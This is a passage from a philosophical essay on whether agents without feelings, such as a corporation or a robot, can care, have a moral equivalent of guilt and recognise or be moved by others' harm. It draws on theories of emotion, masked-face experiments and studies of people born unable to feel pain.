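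In *Emotional Reason* (2001), Bennett Helm defines emotions as "felt evaluations". A potter whose workshop stands beside a rising river, for example, is afraid, and on Helm's view her fear consists in being pained by the danger to the workshop. The fear also commits her to other emotions, so she ought to be relieved if the water falls and sad if the flood ruins her kilns. If she were indifferent to both outcomes, it would be hard to believe that she had been afraid for the workshop. Helm thinks that for the workshop to matter to her is for her to have a coherent pattern of such pleasures and pains focused on it. A chess computer adjusts its play to reach checkmate, but nothing matters to it, because caring about a goal takes more than pursuing it.

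If Helm is right, Acme could clean up rivers for a century without caring about any of them. It is less clear how much his account depends on the pain. Much of what distinguishes the potter from the chess computer is that each of her reactions commits her to others, and together they direct her attention and effort to the workshop. An agent without conscious experience might have reactions connected in the same way. Helm would answer that these would be cold judgements, with nothing in them to make the workshop important. That answer assumes that only feeling can make a reaction more than a cold judgement, which is a claim about emotion in general.

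### Theories of emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates the components of fear using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges that the bear is dangerous, her heart races, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops, she is inclined to run, and her attention narrows to the bear. Theorists mostly agree that a typical case of fear has all of these components. They disagree about which of them make it fear, which the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls "the problem of parts".

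William James argued in 1884 that "our feeling of [bodily] changes as they occur IS the emotion". On this view, a hiker who sees a bear is frightened because she feels her body tremble, whereas common sense says that she trembles because she is frightened. James thought that if we imagined a strong fear and took away the feeling of the pounding heart, the shallow breath and the weak legs, only a cold recognition of danger would remain. The Open University's teaching material on emotion explains that he extended the claim to moral life. Unless we "thrill" at a just act or "tingle" at a generous one, we have judged it correctly but have had no emotion about it. By that standard, Acme's board recognised that the company was responsible for the pollution, but its proceedings involved no guilt.

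James's subtraction removes the bodily feelings and asks what is left in consciousness, so it is unsurprising that he finds little emotion there. But the hiker's heart could still pound, and she could still be ready to run, without her feeling either, and the exercise doesn't show whether that would be fear. His theory also has trouble explaining why people give reasons for their emotions. A man can defend his anger by pointing to the contempt in someone's voice, but he can't give reasons like that for the taste of chocolate.

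Antonio Damasio kept the bodily reactions in James's theory but used the word "emotion" for the reactions rather than the experience of them. He did so partly because the reactions can affect what people do before they become aware of them, as Björnsson and Hess explain. An emotion in Damasio's sense can therefore be unfelt without contradiction. But a follower of James can accept all of Damasio's findings and describe the early reactions as causes of an emotion that hasn't yet begun. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues, 2012) attributes a view of this kind to the psychologist Robert Zajonc.

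Other theorists begin with what an emotion is about. The psychologist Richard Lazarus linked each emotion to an appraisal of one's situation, so that anger goes with an insult, fear with danger and sadness with loss. Many philosophers in this tradition identify the emotion with the appraisal. On their view, being angry may require no more feeling than believing that someone has insulted you does. Psychologists more often regard the appraisal as the cause of the emotion, which leaves open whether the emotion itself has to be felt. Motivational theorists such as Nico Frijda identify emotions with states of readiness to act, such as the urge to flee or to strike. Urges are usually felt, but the definition concerns what they make an agent ready to do.

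Ordinary speech allows for emotions that nobody notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an unconscious fear of failing in life among the things people call emotions. A woman might turn down promotions for thirty years out of such a fear and sincerely deny ever being afraid. But when we say she has this fear, we may partly mean that she would feel it if she were honest with herself, so the example doesn't show that she could have it without being able to feel anything.

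The most thorough attempt to describe emotion without relying on feeling is Adolphs and Andler's *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018). They imagine aliens who are excellent scientists but have no concept of conscious experience, and who try to explain the life they observe on Earth. The aliens can explain a reflex by its stimulus alone. But a smell, a shadow or a snapping twig can each alarm a deer, and an alarmed deer may run, freeze or hide. To explain how so many causes lead to so many kinds of behaviour, the aliens would have to suppose that the deer has internal states. Adolphs and Andler think some of these would roughly correspond to what we call emotions. They identify each state by its causes and effects, and they accept that a robot could have one.

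Adolphs and Andler leave feelings out of their account of emotion for the time being because feelings are so hard to study, and they make no claim about what emotions "really are". Infants and animals cannot report their feelings, and because hunger and pain are also unpleasant and motivating, it is difficult to say what distinguishes an emotional feeling from any other. Researchers have mostly studied vision without considering what seeing is like, and Adolphs and Andler propose studying emotion the same way. This is a sensible research method, but it doesn't support Björnsson and Hess, because leaving feelings out of the research is not evidence that emotions can exist without being felt.

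Adolphs and Andler are inclined to say that the awe people feel at a piece of music may not be an emotion, if there is nothing to it but how it feels. Many people would conclude instead that Adolphs and Andler's approach has left something out. They also think that what a state is for depends on its history, so they deny that an exact duplicate of a person would have emotions at the moment it came into existence, even though it would claim to have them. A functional account can therefore require more than the right behaviour. Acme would at least meet the requirement of having a history, since its policies have one.

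### An experiment with hidden faces

We cannot settle by definition whether emotional reactions ever occur without being felt. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried to produce unfelt reactions. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were and then had them classify faces on a screen as male or female. Each face had a neutral expression and appeared for 400 milliseconds, just after another face had appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. In the first round, the hidden faces were all neutral. In the next, each student was exposed to eight happy faces, eight angry ones or eight more neutral ones.

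The students then rated how pleasant they felt and how aroused they were. Before or after these ratings, they received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink and could pour and drink as much as they liked. The experimenters secretly recorded how much they poured and drank. The table gives estimates for a student well above average in thirst, adjusted for that student's responses in the first round.

| Thirsty students | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
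|---|---|---|---|
| Drink poured (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
| Drink consumed (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
| Pleasantness of mood (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after hidden happy faces as after hidden angry ones. Their moods did not differ reliably, and the small difference in mood was in the opposite direction to the difference in drinking. The faces had no reliable effect on students who weren't thirsty.

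In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip and rated their mood on twenty words, such as "irritable" and "enthusiastic". Thirsty students who judged the drink straight away were willing to pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Again there was no reliable change in mood. Winkielman and colleagues argue that the faces did more than plant the idea of something good or bad. Such an idea, they say, should have affected every judgement of the drink, but after happy faces students wanted it more without finding it any sweeter or more delicious.

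These were small experiments, and a failure to find a change in mood is weak evidence that there was none, as the researchers acknowledge. Shevrin and colleagues also question the test used to check that the faces were invisible. Winkielman's team had flashed a face and asked students to pick it out from a pair, and the students did no better than chance. But both faces in the pair had the same expression, so the test measured whether students could tell which person they had seen, not whether they could tell a smile from a scowl. In an earlier study by Murphy and Zajonc, under conditions at least as difficult, people choosing between different expressions did clearly better than chance. Winkielman's students may therefore have seen the expressions faintly without realising it.

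The same doubt applies to the reaction. People at a noisy party sometimes realise that they have just heard a remark from another conversation, though they weren't aware of hearing it at the time. On one interpretation, they had the experience before they had access to it, in Block's sense of access. A student's reaction to a smile might similarly have felt like something even if the student couldn't report it. Mood questionnaires can only measure what people can report, so they cannot rule this out.

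Howard Shevrin believed in unconscious emotional reactions and his co-author Jaak Panksepp did not, so they designed two experiments together. They showed people pleasant and unpleasant words under conditions in which people couldn't tell whether anything had appeared. In both experiments, switching from one kind of word to the other changed how powerful participants felt but not how pleasant they felt. The results are compatible with two explanations. The words may have caused unconscious pleasure and displeasure, which showed up indirectly as a change in the sense of power. Or the brain may have registered the words' meaning, and this altered a conscious mood without any unconscious emotion.

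Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the drinking experiment with 50 students and partly replicated it. Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and the difference was again larger in thirsty students, though overall it was only narrowly significant. Faces shown for 200 milliseconds had much the same effect as faces shown for 10, and neither changed the students' reported mood. This makes the visibility problem a little less important, since it suggests that people can see a smile clearly, react to it, and still report no change in how they feel. A second experiment with 48 students found a similar effect for visible pictures of things like dogs and guns, but thirst made no difference to it. Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about unconscious emotion "tentative" and say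 that confirming the absence of a felt change would ideally take much larger samples.

If the students' reactions were completely unfelt, they would be a counterexample to the claim that every positive or negative reaction is felt when it happens, but we could conclude little from them about Acme. The students were conscious people who could taste the drink, and the faces affected how much they drank only when they were already thirsty. Reactions that a feeling creature sometimes doesn't notice may still depend on its ability to feel. Similarly, an experienced driver can get home with her mind on something else, but it doesn't follow that someone who had never paid attention to a road could drive.

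The experiments are also consistent with the view defended in *Zombies Incorporated* that a mental state must at least be possible to experience. Winkielman and colleagues mention other studies in which people could not consciously see gory scenes or pictures of snakes but still became anxious. So the students' reactions may be of a kind they could have felt with a stronger stimulus, whereas Acme could never feel any of its states. Wanting a little more of a soft drink is also very different from feeling guilty. Guilt requires believing that one is to blame, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a person could believe this without knowing it.

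### The case against unfelt emotions

The simplest reason to think that emotions must be felt is that most people seem to use the word that way. Even Freud, who believed in unconscious wishes, thought that emotion could only be conscious. But ordinary usage is less clear about organisations. Björnsson and Hess cite research by Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian that found some willingness to attribute even felt states to companies, with considerable differences between cultures. Other researchers suspect that people who do this are really talking about the employees. These surveys also measure only how people talk, and people might be wrong about what their emotions consist of.

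Panksepp argued on biological grounds that emotions are by nature felt. He thought that they give an animal its basic sense of good and bad, which sustains its behaviour, and that they could not do this unconsciously. In his view, they arise deep in the brainstem and are conscious from the start. Damasio, Berridge and Winkielman accept much of his description of these old parts of the brain, but they think that the processes there are largely unconscious until they interact with the cortex. The biology is therefore unsettled, and even if Panksepp is right about animals, Björnsson and Hess could answer that a company gets its sense of good and bad from somewhere else, such as a ranking of priorities that its managers have to follow.

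Another worry is that without feeling, nothing would unite the parts of an emotion. A scientist might build a model of fear with variables for threat, attention and readiness to flee, but it isn't obvious why we should call this collection fear rather than just list the variables. Emotion Researcher's *A Science of Emotion without Feelings* suggests that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux may give feeling such importance because it might be the only thing that makes emotion more than a collection of other processes. Adolphs and Andler would look for the unity in the role that the whole collection plays in an animal's life. That seems a reasonable reply, since a heart is also a collection of parts, and we can easily explain why it counts as one organ.

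The most persuasive argument, I suspect for many people, is closer to Helm's.

If nothing ever pleases or pains an agent, it seems that nothing is good or bad from its point of view. It may promote some events and prevent others, as a thermostat does with temperatures, but it doesn't mind how they turn out. A functionalist can say that minding is a matter of how deeply an event disturbs an agent's plans and how much the agent will give up to put it right. A thermostat scores very low on both measures and a person scores high. The two sides disagree about whether a high enough score would amount to minding, and neither has an argument that the other is bound to accept.

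Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* summarises Sepinwall's argument that companies are not blameworthy, because we can blame only those who experience guilt, guilt requires feelings, and companies have none. (Sepinwall does not intend this as an excuse for corporate wrongdoing.) James would have agreed that guilt requires feelings, but no theory of emotion can establish that we can blame only those who experience guilt, since that is a claim about blame. We also need to know why guilt is a condition of being open to blame.

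### Moral equivalents and the charge of changing the subject

Björnsson and Hess can avoid choosing among theories of emotion because they claim only that Acme can have a moral equivalent of guilt. They contrast their approach with that of Bryce Huebner, who argues that some groups literally have emotions such as fear. A better theory of fear could undermine his conclusion. If James was right, Acme has no guilt, but Björnsson and Hess can accept this and ask what difference it makes to whether others may hold Acme accountable.

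Caring can be treated the same way. Acme might literally care about the river on Frankfurt's account, and also on Shoemaker's and Jaworska's if functional states can be emotions and Acme has enough of them. On Helm's account it cannot. Björnsson and Hess don't need to settle this dispute, because they require only the capacities to recognise what matters, respond to it non-strategically and correct oneself after failing.

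One reply to the worry that companies can't feel guilty or care is that they can do something equivalent. A critic may object that this changes the subject. Whether the objection is fair depends on why we want guilt. If you borrow ten pounds from a friend, you can repay her with any ten-pound note. But if you borrow her grandmother's ring and lose it, a perfect copy won't make things right, because she wanted that ring. An equivalent of guilt is good enough if guilt matters for what it does, as money does, but not if victims are entitled to guilt itself.

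The term "moral equivalent" can't settle which of these is right. By definition, a moral equivalent of guilt has everything that moral agency requires of guilt. If moral agency requires the feeling, Acme's state is not an equivalent, however closely it resembles guilt in other respects. Björnsson and Hess therefore avoid the dispute about what emotions are, but they have to answer the question of what accountability requires. It is fair of them to insist on that question, since it was the one at issue all along. A critic who says that an unfelt state is "not really guilt" may be correct about the word but still has to explain what a wronged person would be missing.

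## Recognising harm without ever having felt any

Among other things, a wronged person might want the wrongdoer to understand what he did to her. Suppose a man who has never felt pain, grief or discomfort breaks a colleague's wrist. He may know that he damaged a joint and that people object to this, but it is natural to doubt that he sees what was so bad about it. This doubt concerns the first of Björnsson and Hess's three capacities, recognising what matters morally. An agent with no experience would have to recognise suffering in others without ever having felt any.

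### Véliz's argument from understanding

In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that zombies, beings that behave like people but feel nothing, could not be moral agents. They could give to charity or betray their friends, but being able to do good and harm is not enough, since a hurricane can do harm too. To be accountable, an agent has to guide its actions by recognising the claims that others have on it. Véliz thinks this takes a sense of what it feels like to be harmed, which an agent can get only from experience.

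In Véliz's example, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it is painful, and the zombie stops. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason, which was her pain. It may only be complying with a request or following a rule against stepping on feet.

The argument would prove too much if it required an agent to have suffered every harm it could be blamed for, since hardly anyone could then be blamed for much. Véliz asks for far less. Someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Similar experiences make empathy easier, but a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. With that much, people can run what Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". They imagine what an act would do to someone, remember what physical pain is like, and flinch. The flinch tells them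 that the act would hurt, and it also puts them off doing it. (Véliz holds that a being without feelings cannot value anything either, but that is a claim about what moves an agent more than about what it can recognise.)

An agent that didn't know what suffering was might still use its outward signs as a guide. Véliz imagines a programmer who tries to prevent suffering by instructing a computer never to make people frown or cry. The rule fails when a child needs a vaccination that will make them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but there will always be another case that nobody thought of.

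That objection is good against an agent that simply tries to prevent crying, but much weaker against one that treats crying as evidence of pain and tries to prevent the pain. Such an agent can see that the needle hurts briefly and the disease may hurt for weeks. People also rely on signs, since nobody feels anyone else's pain. Véliz needs to show that an agent without experience could not even think of these as signs of pain.

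### Concepts of pain and of wrongness

Semler, who defends the opposite view, wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject under Véliz's supervision. The thesis, Semler (2025), *On Artificial Moral Agency*, takes the same approach as the article on moral agency without consciousness. In the article, Semler imagines that engineers have asked a group of philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, and that the engineers can supply everything except consciousness. Semler identifies four capacities the robot would need: it must act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. For each, Semler considers where experience seems most likely to be indispensable and argues that the robot could manage without it. Anyone who still thinks the robot falls short must either explain why it does not properly have one of the four or name a fifth.

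Véliz objects that the robot would not properly have the concept of pain. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than producing the right word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary must also be able to think that cats are cute, and someone with moral concepts must be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. But having a concept often requires no particular experience. A person can know what sandpaper is without ever having touched any, even if its roughness is an important part of the concept.

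Pain is a harder case than sandpaper because how it feels seems to be what matters most about it. Semler replies that we can think about pain in two ways. I can think of my own pain in terms of how it feels. When I see you holding a burnt hand under the tap, I use a third-person concept of pain as a state that burns cause and that you want to end. An unfeeling agent could have the second concept without the first. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and how to fulfil them.

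An agent that has never felt pain could still think about it, as whatever state makes people flinch, limp and plead. A concept can pick something out by its causes and effects alone, which is how physicists think about electrons. People do normally draw on their own pain to think about someone else's. When I think that your hand hurts, I seem to be thinking that you are in the kind of state I was in when I burnt mine. An unfeeling agent couldn't make that comparison, but it would be thinking about the same state that the rest of us feel, and would lack only the knowledge of what that state is like.

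According to Semler, Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without mastering "the normative attribution of certain emotions", which means knowing when emotions such as guilt and anger are warranted. Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light coming from whatever she touches. She can say that the tomato is red and the lettuce green, and she can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But colours are also connected with moods, such as calmness and tiredness, because of how they look. Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp these connections, and that an agent without moral emotions would have the same trouble with wrongness.

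Semler answers that the blind woman can learn that blue makes people calm, and can study the brain to find out why. She might even work out for herself that red suggests anger, because blood and fire are red. Even if she never quite grasps a few of these connections, it seems harsh to conclude that she has no concept of red. Semler compares her with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about the world but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but Semler thinks they take it for granted that she already had the concept.

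The comparison also has a gap, because knowing when an emotion is warranted is different from having it. A referee can know which tackles deserve a player's fury without being furious, and a historian can judge that a dead king ought to have felt ashamed. Both have presumably felt anger and shame at some time, though, and Rodogno also argues that people need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness. Children may well learn it that way, but Semler replies that another kind of agent might learn it from examples or explicit definitions. Both Semler's suggestion and the claim that there is only one way to learn the concept are speculative.

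### Understanding what one has not been through

Understanding why an act is wrong takes more than using a word correctly. To describe this understanding, Semler relies on a list of six abilities drawn up by the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose it is wrong to leave a dog in a hot car because the dog will suffer. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and restate it in her own words. She can conclude from the dog's suffering that leaving it there is wrong, and can give the suffering as the reason when told only that it is wrong. The last two abilities are drawing the conclusion from the reason and giving the reason for the conclusion in a similar case, such as a rabbit left in a greenhouse. Someone who had only been told by a friend that leaving the dog was wrong might have none of these abilities.

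None of the six abilities on Hills's list seems to require feeling. But they concern the link between a reason and a conclusion, and Véliz could accept that an unfeeling agent grasps the link while doubting that it grasps the reason. The agent says that leaving the dog is wrong because the dog will suffer. If we ask what is bad about suffering, it can answer that animals struggle to escape it. A person might not have a better answer. She might say only that suffering is awful, but she would know from experience what she meant.

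Semler replies that people understand the importance of many things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. A man would get off too lightly if he could plead that he has no idea what it is like to be a woman in his workplace. Cillian, who has never had a disloyal friend, can know enough about disloyalty to avoid it, though he may understand it better after a friend betrays him. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus, yet many people understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

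Semler also draws on the philosopher Lidal Dror's work on oppression. Dror accepts that members of an oppressed group tend to know more about their oppression than outsiders do, but says this is because they have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to find out. An outsider may never know exactly how the hurt feels, but the most important thing to know is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how badly.

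Véliz would point out that everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler anticipates this and argues that a little experience of one's own does not explain much of a person's moral understanding. Mel has been sad at times, but if she tells a friend with severe depression that she therefore understands what he is going through, he can reasonably object. So if Mel does understand the moral importance of depression, she probably learned it mostly by listening to people who have it, rather than from her own sadness.

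But this doesn't refute Véliz, who says that some experience is necessary, not that it is sufficient. If you know some English, you can look up any word you don't know in an English dictionary. That doesn't mean a person who knew no English could learn the whole language from the same dictionary. They may need to learn a few words some other way first, even if those words don't particularly help with the one they are looking up. Similarly, someone might need to have felt a few pains and pleasures before descriptions of other people's suffering mean anything to them.

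The comparison is not entirely fair, because the unfeeling agent has more than descriptions to go on. It can watch what people do when they are hurt, what they give up to make it stop, and how they are years later. It is more like someone who learns English by living in London, although it can never feel the hurt that people talk about.

We cannot check how well such an agent would do. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the claim that one could exist is therefore partly speculative. The closest thing to a test is to study people who lack one very important kind of feeling.

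### People who have never felt physical pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born with a rare disorder of the nerves that usually carry pain signals. They are mentally normal and can feel a light touch. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared how such patients and a control group judged the pain of others. The study had twelve patients, according to the description of the procedure in Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006). Long pinpricks, hard pressure, pinching and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C caused them no discomfort, and they did not grimace or pull away.

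In one task, the patients read about painful events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or being bitten by a mosquito, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt someone else. Their ratings did not differ from the control group's. They were also about as likely as the control group to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder landing on his back or a gymnast falling from a bar, they gave significantly lower pain ratings than the control group did. Their ratings also varied more, and they were less upset. The clips did not show the victims' faces or include their cries.

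People who have never felt physical pain can learn what hurts and can see that someone is hurting. Both results support Semler's third-person concept of pain. They had more trouble judging how much an injury hurt when they had neither a familiar description nor a reaction to go on. This could matter a great deal morally, because some victims hide their pain or have no way to express it. The size of the error is uncertain because the researchers compared the patients' ratings with those of other viewers, not with what the skateboarder would have said. The patients might also have done better with training, as doctors learn which fractures are the most painful.

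The patients and the control group had similar scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy. Patients with higher scores gave higher ratings of pain, both for the faces and for the accidents, but there was no such relationship in the control group. This result is a problem for Semler because the questionnaire measured how far people tend to feel what others feel, so another feeling seems to have made up for the missing one. However, a correlation among twelve patients is hard to interpret. People who score highly on empathy probably also pay more attention to others and think about them more, and either habit might explain the better judgements even if the feeling of empathy played no part.

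A second study used brain scans. According to one popular theory, people understand another person's pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. If so, seeing an injury should affect the brain less in someone who has never felt pain. Danziger and two other colleagues scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy people as they looked at injured body parts and at faces in pain. In the researchers' account, quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), they told participants to imagine how the person in the picture felt, and expected less activity in the patients' anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two areas associated with pain. As Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, the two areas responded in both groups.

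There were other differences. The more active these areas were in the healthy participants, the more physically aroused they became, but this was not true of the patients. Only in the patients did higher empathy scores go with more activity in areas along the middle of the brain that people use to take another's perspective. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* quotes Danziger as saying that for them the process is "far from automatic". The patients seem to reach by effort a judgement that other people reach more directly. (The scans couldn't measure the amygdala, which is important in emotion, so some automatic response may have gone undetected.)

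The direct route appears to depend on a person's own sense of pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when hypnosis reduced people's own pain, their brains also responded less to other people's pain. It also suggests that growing up without pain may have changed how the patients' brains developed. If both are right, people ordinarily use their own pain to recognise pain in others, but someone who has never felt pain can develop another way to do it.

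How much this helps Semler depends on what the other method uses. Danziger's team suggested that the brain activity they saw reflected how emotionally unpleasant the pictures were. The same areas respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have been drawing on times when they were lonely or bereaved. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that people with this condition feel distress at pictures of injuries. One case report, reproduced in *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009), describes a patient whose only experience of pain was a headache, which the report connects with the loss of a loved one.

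All of the patients therefore had the minimal acquaintance with pleasure and pain that Véliz asks for. The studies are evidence against the cruder view that nobody can recognise physical pain without having felt it, but they can't show whether someone who had never felt anything could recognise it. The 2006 paper mentions Andrew Miller's novel *Ingenious Pain*, whose hero is born unable to feel pain and becomes a skilled but unfeeling surgeon. A real person like him would be a better test of Véliz's claim than any of the patients.

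### Will the joke humiliate her?

Most of the harms people do to one another at work or at home are less obvious than a broken ankle. Suppose an agent with no feelings has to give a speech at Ruth's retirement party. It knows a funny story about the day Ruth forgot her words in front of two hundred clients, and it has to decide whether telling it would humiliate her.

To humiliate someone is, roughly, to lower her in the eyes of people whose opinion she values, in a way she can't easily answer. So it matters whether Ruth tells the story herself, whether some people at the party haven't heard it, and whether she could joke in return or would look like a bad sport if she protested at all. The agent remembers that Ruth often tells people how she once got lost on the way to a conference, but has never mentioned the forgotten speech, and that she stopped giving presentations that year. It concludes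 that the story would humiliate her. It can explain why, and it can see that the story would be harmless if Ruth chose to tell it herself over lunch. The agent has used the abilities on Hills's list without needing to feel anything.

A human colleague might have recognised the harm in a second by picturing herself in Ruth's chair and wincing. The wince might even alert her to a problem she wasn't looking for, whereas the agent has to think to ask whether there is one. The agent is also in much the same position as the patients who watched the accidents. Ruth hasn't heard the joke yet, so the agent can't read her face and has to infer the harm from the event alone. The patients tended to guess too low, at least by other people's standards, and the agent might too.

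But a wince can also mislead, because it shows how the colleague would feel in Ruth's place, and Ruth may feel differently. A man who loves being teased could picture himself in her place and feel only amusement. He would do better to ask the agent's questions.

The agent also has to weigh how bad the humiliation would be against how much the story would entertain sixty guests. It can learn that people remember such evenings for decades and will go to some trouble to avoid them. If it gives this proper weight and drops the story because of what it would do to Ruth, it has noticed what mattered. Véliz could still say that the agent doesn't know what it has spared her. That seems true, but it is hard to see what the agent would have done differently if it had known. If the agent had worked all this out and told the story anyway, never having been humiliated would be a poor excuse.

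### A source of moral knowledge or a condition of it

If feeling is only a source of moral knowledge, an agent without it might get the same knowledge elsewhere, as a deaf man can learn from a flashing light that someone is at the door. If feeling is a condition of moral knowledge, an agent without it cannot get that knowledge at all. Feeling looks like a source for most of what an agent needs to recognise. Semler points out that even people learn that others are in pain by seeing it, hearing about it, or reasoning about what must have happened. Semler grants that an agent without feeling might have to be more alert in these ways to compensate, and the results with the accident videos suggest that this would not be easy.

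An agent might still need a little experience of pain to understand morality at all. Semler thinks anyone who holds this view must explain why an agent can't understand that cruelty is wrong simply by knowing, among other things, that pain is bad, and why a slight acquaintance with pain would help it understand morality in general.

Véliz's argument seems weaker on the second point. Many wrongs need not hurt anyone. A man can rig an election without being found out, or break a promise to a friend who has died. Semler counts equality and democracy among the concepts with no obvious connection with experience, and an unfeeling agent could presumably see what was wrong with rigging the vote. So even if Véliz is right about pain, the agent would fail to understand one part of morality and might be accountable for the rest. It would still not be fully accountable, since it could not properly be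 blamed for cruelty.

Imagine a doctor who refuses pain relief to women in labour because she thinks they exaggerate. Years later she has a baby and says she had had no idea how much it hurt. We can believe her. She has learned what the pain is like, and perhaps no amount of reading could have taught her that. But few of her former patients would accept this as an excuse. They had told her how much it hurt and she had every reason to believe them, so she could have had the understanding we blame her for lacking without giving birth.

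A defender of Véliz will say that the doctor had at least stubbed her toe, so she had some experience of pain to build on. But we seem to blame her because she ignored good evidence that her patients were in agony, and an agent that had never felt anything could have had the same evidence. Such an agent might still be unable to understand it. Even so, the case suggests that when we expect people to recognise pain, we don't require them to know what it feels like, and that feeling is better regarded as a source of moral knowledge than as a condition of it.

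The women might also want the doctor to know what she put them through, which an unfeeling agent could never do. Whether they are entitled to this depends on what a wrongdoer owes her victims afterwards, but the doctor could have recognised their pain without that knowledge. If she had believed everything they said and still done nothing, her failure would have been a failure of motivation.

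## Being moved by others without feeling for them

A doctor may know that her patient is in agony and still not treat the pain. The agony also has to move her, and on Björnsson and Hess's second condition it has to do so directly, without her calculating what she would gain by helping. In people, a pang of sympathy or conscience often does this. An agent with no feelings would need something else to move it, and several philosophers doubt that anything else could.

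### Jill without fear, Jack without guilt

Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, argues against a combination of views he finds in R. Jay Wallace and others. On these views, holding someone responsible involves emotions such as resentment, but being responsible requires only the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, so someone could be a fair target of resentment without being able to feel resentment or guilt. Russell finds this puzzling and thinks it comes from an overly intellectual picture of what it takes to act on moral reasons.

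Russell asks us to imagine Jill, who cannot feel fear. She is intelligent, and she can say which things are dangerous and predict how frightened people will behave. But danger never stands out to her. Russell compares her world to a black-and-white picture of a scene that everyone else sees in colour. We can find other ways to persuade Jill to be careful, but it would be unreasonable to treat her as if her condition made no difference to how she copes with danger.

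Jack has the same trouble with morality. He knows the rules and what happens to people who break them, but he is never indignant or ashamed, and can only imitate people who are. Russell thinks moral considerations stand out less to Jack because no emotion draws his attention to them, and that he also lacks an independent motive for complying with them. Jack wants to avoid punishment and other people's hostility, whereas a normal person is troubled by blame partly because she accepts the standard she has broken. Russell concludes that Jack is not fully responsible, though he does not class him with infants and animals.

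However, Jill's difficulties may not come from the missing feeling. Suppose her sister June doesn't feel fear either, but has a kind of silent alarm. When a railing wobbles, June stops mid-sentence, looks at it and steps back before she has worked out why. Danger is as salient to June as to anyone, and it moves her just as quickly. If June is possible, Jill's problem is that she has no alarm, and Jack's may be similar. Nothing in Russell's description of Jill rules June out, though he could still deny that she is possible.

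His point about motives also leaves out a possibility. Jack responds only to sanctions, and normal people also respond to their own moral feelings, but an agent might keep to a standard simply out of commitment to it, as Acme's policy was meant to do. Russell's own account of normal people suggests this. If blame troubles a woman because she already accepts the standard she broke, then her acceptance might move her, and the pang might only remind her of the standard. Russell would answer that fully appreciating a moral standard includes being able to "feel the appropriate way when violations occur". But that builds feeling into the definition of moral appreciation, and anyone who doubts that feeling is necessary will want a reason to accept the definition.

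Bennett (2021), in *Russell on naturalism and practical reason*, thinks two of Russell's ideas about moral emotions are incompatible. Russell treats these emotions as part of our sensitivity to moral reasons, but he also endorses a theory of motivation derived from David Hume, on which reason can't motivate anyone without some passion. Neither idea clearly requires feeling. If emotions motivate us, some unfelt state might do so just as strongly, and if they are a form of sensitivity, we still need to know why an agent couldn't be sensitive to the same reasons without feeling anything.

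### Whether an unfeeling agent can value anything

Véliz goes further than Russell and claims that "entities that do not feel cannot value". If a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it, then on Véliz's view the weight of the bags only triggers an instruction and is not a reason for the robot. The robot has no desire to spare the woman's arms, and what we might call its values are items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its importance. Véliz quotes Shoemaker's 2003 remark that for an agent without feeling, "all options are on an equal footing".

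Taken literally, that isn't true of the robot, because the numbers rank its options. If it gives people's comfort a high number, it will put down whatever it is doing and pick up the bags. Véliz must mean that the ranking is not the robot's own. One reason Véliz gives is that algorithms cannot question the goals they are given. An algorithm that helps an expensive, low-quality college aim its ads at poor people never considers whether it should stop. This may have been a fair criticism of the algorithms Véliz was writing about in 2021, but it concerns the ability to revise one's goals, not the ability to feel. People don't choose all of their deepest concerns either. The mother in Frankfurt's example did not choose to be unable to give up her child for adoption.

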